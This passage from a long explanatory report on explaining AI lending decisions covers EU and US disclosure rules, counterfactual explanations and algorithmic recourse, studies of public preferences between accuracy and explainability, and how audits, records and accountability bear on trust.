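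Under the same amending law, when a private company's high-risk system is in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. (The ban on certain AI practices applies regardless.) A lender that keeps its current model could therefore argue that it will never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

Borrowers may get a better explanation under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, Article 18(8), as reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, gives the consumer a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* dates the directive's implementation to 20 November 2026. Each member state must put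 the directive into its own law, so applicants in some countries may have to wait.

### No more than four reasons

American lenders had to give reasons long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a refused applicant is entitled to specific reasons. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices make lending more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination. Lawmakers also hoped the notices would teach applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", according to a passage from the law's history quoted in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst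 and Raghavan, 2019).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives its official interpretation of the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must disclose all of its principal reasons for a decision. The comment sets no maximum but says, without giving evidence, that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The comment's example is "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

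Lenders may choose among several methods for picking the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Here is what that method would produce for two applicants to the lender with the points table, if people with 7 or 8 points count as having just passed:

| Applicant | Score | Reasons in the notice | What would bring approval |
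|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, missed payments, steady job, owns a home | 3 | Income; payment history | Both changes together |
| High income, clean record, no steady job, rents | 6 | Length of employment; home ownership | Either change alone |

Each notice accurately lists two factors, but neither applicant can tell from it whether one change would be enough for approval. It would be for the second applicant but not for the first. Barocas and colleagues point out that this method identifies an applicant's worst deficiencies without using the pass mark as its point of comparison, whereas a counterfactual identifies the nearest route to approval.

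Lenders that use AI now have less official guidance on explaining their decisions to applicants. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they owed applicants specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. A later circular dealt with the sample forms that lenders use for their notices. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

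The withdrawal did not repeal the rule that the circulars interpreted. A lender that uses a neural network must still disclose the actual principal reasons, and the official comment makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. Complying may be difficult, though, because LIME and SHAP can rank the same factors differently. A lender that uses one of them to pick four reasons can't be sure it has picked the right ones.

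### Official standards without legal force

Other official documents, which lenders don't have to follow, call for more than these laws. The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four principles. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, the people who receive these explanations should be able to understand them, and the explanations should correctly describe how the system reached its output. Fourth, the system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when confidence in its output is high enough. A refusal letter to a self-employed applicant could meet the first three principles even if the lender had never tested the model on self-employed people.

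The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, worked with the Alan Turing Institute on *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), which lists six types of explanation:

- Rationale: why the system reached the decision.
- Responsibility: who is accountable, and whom to ask for a review.
- Data: what information went into the decision, and where it came from.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias.
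- Safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the system is.
- Impact: what effects the system may have on people and society.

Most research on AI explanations concerns the first type. An applicant who thinks a bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment would find the second and third more useful.

### From a true reason to a usable one

"Low income" is a true reason for the refusal, and it belongs in an American notice. It is poor advice, because the applicant would reach only 6 points with a higher income. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly to close this gap. They gave the example of someone whom a lender turns down with an income of £30,000 and who would have received the loan with £45,000. The ideal counterfactual makes the smallest change that produces the result the person wants:

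minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = approve

Here *x* is the applicant's file, *x*′ is the altered file, *f* is the model, and *d* measures the distance between the two files. Pounds and years have no common scale, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies among people. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the smallest change isn't always the most useful.

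The smallest change may also be impossible. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* gives the example of advice to change one's age from 50 to 25. Research on recourse therefore restricts the search to changes that a person can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) developed a formulation of this for models that add up weighted facts, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) calls it canonical. In simplified form, it is:

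minimise cost(*a*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

The action *a* is a set of changes to the file, and *A*(*x*) contains the actions this person can take. If no action in *A*(*x*) leads to approval, the person has no recourse.

Suppose people can change their income, job and housing but can't undo a missed payment. Eight of the sixteen kinds of applicant have missed payments, and none of them can get above 6 points. So eight of the thirteen kinds the lender refuses have no recourse, including the applicant with 3 points. The other five have clean records and could all reach 7. Checking each refusal letter separately might not reveal this pattern. The lender could change the pattern by counting only payments missed in the past two years. The refused applicant could then wait, earn more and reapply.

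### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues argue that such advice depends on easily overlooked assumptions. One is that a change in the file corresponds to something a person can do. Someone who needs a higher income could ask for a raise, work more hours or change employer, and each of these may affect other facts in the file.

For example, an applicant who rents and has a low income, a clean record and a steady job scores 5. The lender correctly says that a high income would have raised the score to 8. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which adds 3 points for income but takes away 2 because the job is new. The score is now 6, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was true only if everything else stayed the same, but the applicant acted on it by changing jobs.

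Conversely, a counterfactual can present changes as separate tasks when one action could achieve them together. For example, an applicant with a clean record who has a low income, a new job and no home scores 3. The counterfactual might list a higher income and more time in the same job, but waiting two years for a promotion could achieve both.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, say that counterfactuals show people what would have to be different, but not how to change it. They propose finding the smallest set of actions that would lead to approval, given what each action causes. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) illustrates the difference with a homeowner who wants a loan for renovations. He could learn that he would have qualified with $10,000 more income, or that the bank could approve the loan if he extended his mortgage from 10 years to 20. Only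 the second tells him what to do. But the causal approach requires knowing how actions affect the facts used in the decision, and *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that this information is rarely available in practice.

It is also hard to say which change is smallest. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. Suppose incomes typically vary by $10,000 and time in a job by two years. By the scaling described above, the raise counts as a change of 0.5 and the wait as 0.25, so the method would rank waiting as the smaller change. But waiting is bad advice for someone who needs the money now and could get a raise tomorrow. How much a fact varies among applicants doesn't show how hard it is for a particular applicant to change it.

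Advice can also go out of date. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that existing methods assume the model stays fixed and nothing else changes except through the applicant's actions. If the lender raised the pass mark from 7 to 8 while someone was working towards exactly 7, that person would be refused again despite following the advice. A lender could prevent this by promising to honour its advice for a set period, at the risk of making loans that its newer model would reject.

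The lender also chooses which advice to give. The applicant with 6 points who has neither a steady job nor a home could qualify by getting either. A lender that sells mortgages might mention only the home. Barocas and colleagues warn that businesses may use this power for their own benefit. Even a well-meaning lender has to guess what is best for the applicant or ask for more private information. Showing every route would avoid the guesswork, but it could eventually reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret. For consumer credit, letting applicants choose their own route seems more important than protecting that secrecy.

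### What people would do with the advice

Studies with people support the complaint that the smallest change is not always the best one to suggest. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 participants compared pairs of changes that would each have reversed a loan refusal. When one change was tailored to how much the participant cared about each fact and the other was the smallest possible, participants chose the tailored one 80.2% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

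The researchers also tried to find how much change people would accept. For example, if someone preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 over reducing the loan from $10,000 to $9,000, the interviewer increased the required income in steps of $500 until the person switched or rejected both. Knowing these limits would help a lender, since an applicant may consider a small raise achievable but not a large one. However, the loan applications were invented, so participants didn't actually have to raise their income.

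*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a Japanese study in which people imagined that a lender had refused them and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to carry out each of five plans. Willingness correlated only moderately with the mathematical size of the change, so a method that minimises this size will often recommend a plan other than the one the person would be most willing to carry out.

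*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that people generally see counterfactuals as more actionable than lists of important factors, especially after bad news. But it also cites evidence that counterfactuals may be worse than such lists when they don't fit a person's needs. People were more satisfied when they could say what they preferred, so a lender might ask applicants which facts they can change.

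These studies measure preferences and intentions. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), participants played loan officers rather than applicants, and ranked the explanations they would give a customer. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) called for research into what people do after receiving an explanation and how it affects them. To find out, a lender would have to follow refused applicants until they reapplied, and count how many had taken the advice and how many then got the loan.

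### Improving a case and contesting it

A person may accept a decision, at least for the moment, and ask what to change to improve their case, or they may contest it as wrong. Wachter and colleagues list these as separate aims and think counterfactuals can serve both, but an explanation designed to help someone improve their case can fail badly when they want to contest the decision.

Suppose an applicant has a high income, a steady job and a home, but their credit record wrongly shows missed payments. Their score is 6, and correcting the record would raise it to 9. They need to know that the lender counted missed payments, where that information came from, and how to dispute it, but they don't need to change anything about their life. Recourse software that considers only facts the applicant can change would treat the missed payments as fixed, find no way to reach the required 7, and report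 that nothing can be done.

Limiting advice to facts an applicant can change could also hide discrimination. If a lender deducted points from women because of their sex, the advice would never mention it. Barocas and colleagues favor principal reasons on this point because such reasons can include facts the applicant can't change. An applicant who receives only helpful advice might not learn which facts lowered her score, and she may deserve to know them even if she can't act on them.

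The EU court says the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which affects how to read its suggestion about changes in a person's data. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. If she learned that she would have received the contract had she been a man, she couldn't use that as advice, but it would be excellent evidence for a complaint. An explanation that varied only the facts she could change would omit that evidence.

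In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines that would make explanations actionable and link them to enforcement and redress. That link matters because some discrimination shows up only when many cases are compared, as with the lender that secretly counts gender. Under the ruling, a regulator or judge can examine other people's scores, but CK is not guaranteed access to them.

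## Can explanations earn the trust of people who cannot check them?

CK, the customer in the Austrian case, may have to rely on a judge who has seen the formula behind her score. Most people affected by an AI system have no judge looking into their case. The refused applicant can check whether they missed payments, but not whether the lender's model used that fact as the letter describes. Their trust in the letter has to depend on something else, such as the system's record or the people who run it.

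### Accuracy or an explanation

People say they want AI systems to be explainable. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, people rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for an AI system to be explainable even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 for a system that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises pictures. In two later studies with representative samples, the average was 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce, and in a later study they stayed above the midpoint whether a system was 60% or 90% accurate.

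In the last two studies, people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nussberger and colleagues stress that people leaned further towards accuracy when stakes were high and resources scarce, which is also when they had most wanted explanations. But in the larger of the two studies, with 1,344 people, those effects were only 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations.

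The slider also offered a strange choice, because one end meant getting explanations of a system that is never right. Such explanations are worth very little, so even someone who cares a great deal about explanations has a reason to avoid that end. This makes it surprising that the preference for accuracy was so weak.

Two citizens' juries considered more realistic options. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on 36 people in Manchester and Coventry who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems:

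| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors thought a patient offered a kidney mainly needs to know that it matches. In recruitment, they cared less about accuracy, because there may be no single best person for a job. They cared more about reasons that could help a rejected candidate do better next time. In criminal justice, some doubted that AI could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all. The juries didn't discuss lending, but a refused loan resembles the recruitment case, since the applicant may be able to use the reasons.

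The witnesses may have influenced these votes. Those for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could speak for the people affected, while those for the other two cases were people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff. Even so, van der Veer and colleagues make a reasonable case against a single rule for every use of AI. The juries also informed the British guidance, described above, on explaining AI decisions.

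*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports a German study in which over 3,000 people repeatedly chose between two versions of a public algorithm or neither. The policing versions predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries. They also differed in cost, in whether the developers had consulted the people concerned, and in whether anyone outside the software company knew how the algorithm worked. People valued having someone outside the company who knew how it worked about as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries per 100.

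The study concludes that people readily trade transparency for small gains in effectiveness. "Small" is misleading, because going from 5 predicted burglaries to 9.5 nearly doubles the number. When the algorithms caught 85 to 95 of every 100 cases, people valued transparency more than catching 6 extra cases. For the skin cancer algorithm, that means they would have accepted about six more missed cancers per 100 for transparency.

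An average can also hide the views of the people most affected. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the US and UK whether a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI should decide welfare claims. Welfare claimants were about six points less willing to use the AI than non-claimants, on a scale of 0 to 100. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

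When accuracy is equal, people prefer reasoning they recognise. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should reason more as people do. In its survey, 86.6% of respondents could imagine preferring such a system to one that hides its process or one that accurately reports an unfamiliar process. The question was easy to say yes to, because respondents only had to imagine a single case. More tellingly, over a quarter considered it essential that an AI decide as they would with enough time and information. A faithful explanation of unfamiliar reasoning might not be enough to earn these people's trust.

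In all these studies, participants were told how accurate each system was. In real life, someone who can't check an explanation usually can't check a claim about accuracy either. So even if they choose accuracy over explanation, they still need a reason to believe the accuracy figure.

### Reasons, open code and accountability

A government can explain what its algorithm did, or it can make the algorithm itself available for inspection. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared the two in experiments published in 2023. His core finding was that explanations increased trust, according to *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) found the same, but unlike the original experiments, it also found that access to the algorithm mattered. The database therefore lists the replication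 as mixed.

Access to information about an algorithm may matter even to people who never intend to read it. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the UK government, participants had little personal interest in information about public-sector algorithms but thought all of it should be available to citizens and experts. This makes sense if they expect someone else to examine it, since a loan applicant who can't read code may still gain some protection if a journalist checks it.

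People also respond to whether someone has to answer for the system. In two survey experiments, Li and Sun (2025, *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*) found that accountability increased the perceived trustworthiness of both algorithms and officials more than access did. Its effect on trust in the algorithm depended partly on how risky the decision was.

Explanations seem to raise trust almost regardless of their content. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a Dutch police system that gives people recommendations. In a representative sample of 717 people, some read about the procedure, some the reasons for the recommendation, and some both. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second study, with 1,005 people, added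 explanations that told people what to do to get the result they wanted.

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be reacting to the government's effort to explain itself. That effort could be a sign of good intentions, but a police force with a bad system could make it too. Like the empty explanations discussed earlier, these explanations fail the causal test of warranted trust unless a worse system would have produced less convincing ones. The experiments show that governments can gain trust by explaining, but they don't show that this trust is warranted.

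### Having a say in the outcome

Many studies of procedural justice have found that people may accept an unfavourable result if they think the process that led to it was fair. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) divides the sources of this perceived fairness into transparency and control, and tests both with an algorithm that allocates goods.

Their 71 participants worked in 23 groups. Each person said how much they wanted various snacks and drinks, and the algorithm allocated the items, which people got to keep. The researchers then explained the algorithm's rules and showed everyone's preferences beside the results. Finally, the groups could discuss the allocation and change it. After each stage, people rated from 1 to 7 how fair the results were. Lee and colleagues give separate averages for people who at first thought the results fair and those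 who didn't. Combining them gives:

| Stage | Own share | Whole group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation only | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The explanation made little difference on average because it affected people in opposite ways. Some had felt sorry for a person who received an unpopular snack, then saw that this person had wanted it. Others had been happy with their own share until they saw that it was worth less to them than the other shares were to the people who got them. Both reactions are reasonable, and the second is useful if the aim is calibrated trust.

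Ratings rose after people could change the allocation, although only 22% of the groups changed it. Many participants tried alternatives and found that none was better. But every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage also included a conversation, so the higher ratings may have come more from talking to each other than from having control.

The explanation also shifted blame away from the algorithm. Twelve participants blamed bad results on whoever had entered the preferences. Another seven found it hard to complain because the numbers on the screen showed that they had done well. A lender's explanation could have the same effect. An applicant who sees how their missed payments lowered their score may blame themselves and never ask whether the lender should count missed payments so heavily.

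A refused applicant can't rearrange the result, but may be able to appeal, which is the closest equivalent. Dong and colleagues told some of their UK participants that claimants could ask for redress if they felt the AI had wrongly rejected them. The participants believed this, but it did not significantly change their willingness to let the AI decide. Reading about an appeal may affect people's trust less than making one.

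Transparency can help people in ways that asking them about trust wouldn't reveal. *From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight studies of job interviews. Candidates felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm scored them than when a person did. Making the algorithm's evaluation more transparent reduced both to nearly the levels seen with a human interviewer. Employers still had a problem, though, because human evaluators continued to rely on the AI's scores, which failed to distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones.

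### When nobody finds the right explanation in time

Designers often assume that explanation comes before trust, because people trust what they understand. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that trust sometimes has to come first. They treat an explainer's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new idea, the explainer must find a concept that the listener already has and build a path from it to the new idea. But the explainer doesn't know which concepts the listener has, and must try them one at a time. The average number of attempts needed is:

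E(*T*) = *N*ᴿ / (*N*ᴷ + 1)

Here *N*ᴿ is the number of concepts in the explainer's network, and *N*ᴷ is the number the listener shares. With 300 concepts, it takes about 27 attempts on average if the listener shares 10 of them, and 100 if the listener shares only 2.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two people share few concepts. Suppose an explainer has 100 concepts to try and at first considers every number of shared ones, from 0 to 100, equally likely. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two, and so on. If a successful explanation is worth $100 and each attempt costs $15, the two should give up after five failures, because the sixth attempt has a 1/7 chance of success and so is worth about $14.

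Now suppose they really share 10 of the 100 concepts. Five attempts in a row will all fail about 58% of the time. The explanation would usually fail even though both people were honest, rational and eager to succeed, and any of the ten shared concepts would have worked as a starting point.

Truong and colleagues conclude that the more knowledge a system has, the harder it may be for the system to explain itself, since *N*ᴿ is larger, but this follows only if the explainer searches blindly. A chatbot with knowledge of protein folding doesn't have to use it when explaining a decision to a loan applicant, and the applicant can shorten the search by saying which part they don't understand. In other respects the model makes explaining too easy, because it assumes that the listener will accept a path of any length. It therefore proves that good explanations can fail between willing people, but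 doesn't show how often they do.

The model also doesn't show that people should trust what they can't understand. When an explanation fails, the listener can reject the output instead of trusting it. Truong and colleagues recognise this choice, and consider trust a poor substitute for explanation because someone who only accepts a result can't adapt it or pass it on properly. They also worry that language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations, which may win trust and reduce the demand for real ones.

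### Relying on a record

Truong and colleagues suggest that AI systems could earn trust as calculators did, through a record of being right at a particular kind of task. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin was effective, so they prescribed it long before anyone knew how it worked. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be to place trust in people and institutions that deserve it, rather than simply to increase trust.

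Few patients read drug trials. They depend on regulators to read them, and on penalties for manufacturers that conceal bad results. People who rely on a record therefore still need trust, but they place it in those whose job is to test the machine rather than in the machine itself. This is the social trust described in the first section, and it requires the testers to be competent and honest.

Explanations can help fill gaps in records. Nussberger and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whose term "intellectual debt" refers to answers that people use without understanding them. A drug that works for unknown reasons may be dangerous in combination with another drug. Similarly, a hospital might use one AI system to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets a scarce treatment. A good record for each would not show how errors in the first affect the second.

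An overall record may also hide who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are self-employed. The model could be wrong about every self-employed applicant and still have the same overall accuracy. An auditor who separates the results by group would find this without any explanation of the model, but would still have no way to know which refused applicants would have repaid.

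The public may not trust a lender more for commissioning an independent audit. In the German study of policing algorithms, people valued scrutiny by independent experts no more than having the police understand the algorithm. These are very different safeguards, since a police force has an interest in defending its own system. If audits don't increase trust, organisations have less reason to pay for them, which is an argument for making them compulsory.

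Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccine scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. A published explanation would have exposed the excuse immediately, as would a rule that officials are responsible for an allocation however they make it.

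In 2021, Upol Ehsan and colleagues proposed "social transparency", which means showing users inside an organisation how their coworkers treated a system's earlier outputs. A loan officer might see that a coworker had overruled a score of 3 because the missed payments were a bank's error. No feature attribution could reveal that error, because the model had no information about it. But coworkers can share bad habits, so a long list of officers who accepted the score is weak evidence that it was right. The applicant never sees this list and has to trust the officers.

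### Does AI face a higher standard than people?

Human decision-makers are often opaque too. A loan officer who refuses an applicant may be unable to say what decided the case, or may sincerely give the wrong reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard.

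Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises, then opposes it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The second premise looks weak even if the first is true. Perhaps loan officers should be more transparent too, in which case the comparison doesn't excuse the lender. The lender may also have a readable model that works as well as the opaque one, whereas it can't choose an officer whose reasoning it can read. And a biased model affects every applicant, not just those a single officer handles.

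Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard for two kinds of situations. Barez and colleagues justify a double standard on the grounds that others can often check what a person says. That reason is weaker when an officer judges an applicant privately, because the judgement may leave nothing to check.

The best argument against insisting on explanations comes from researchers covered in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. They argue that we delude ourselves about how well we understand human decision-makers, and that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people could harm social welfare. They think a solid track record would ease people's concerns about both human and algorithmic decisions. The magazine replies that the algorithms must first be shown to be more accurate, which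 is a fair condition but hard to meet in lending.

Laws differ on whether human and automated decisions require the same explanation. An American lender owes a refused applicant specific reasons whether an officer or a model made the decision, while the European data protection right covers automated decisions. The American rule seems better on this point, because the refusal harms the applicant equally either way. But it is reasonable to demand more evidence about the model, since that evidence is easier to obtain. An auditor can submit the same file to a model a thousand times, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the decisions, but this wouldn't work with a loan officer, who would remember the file.
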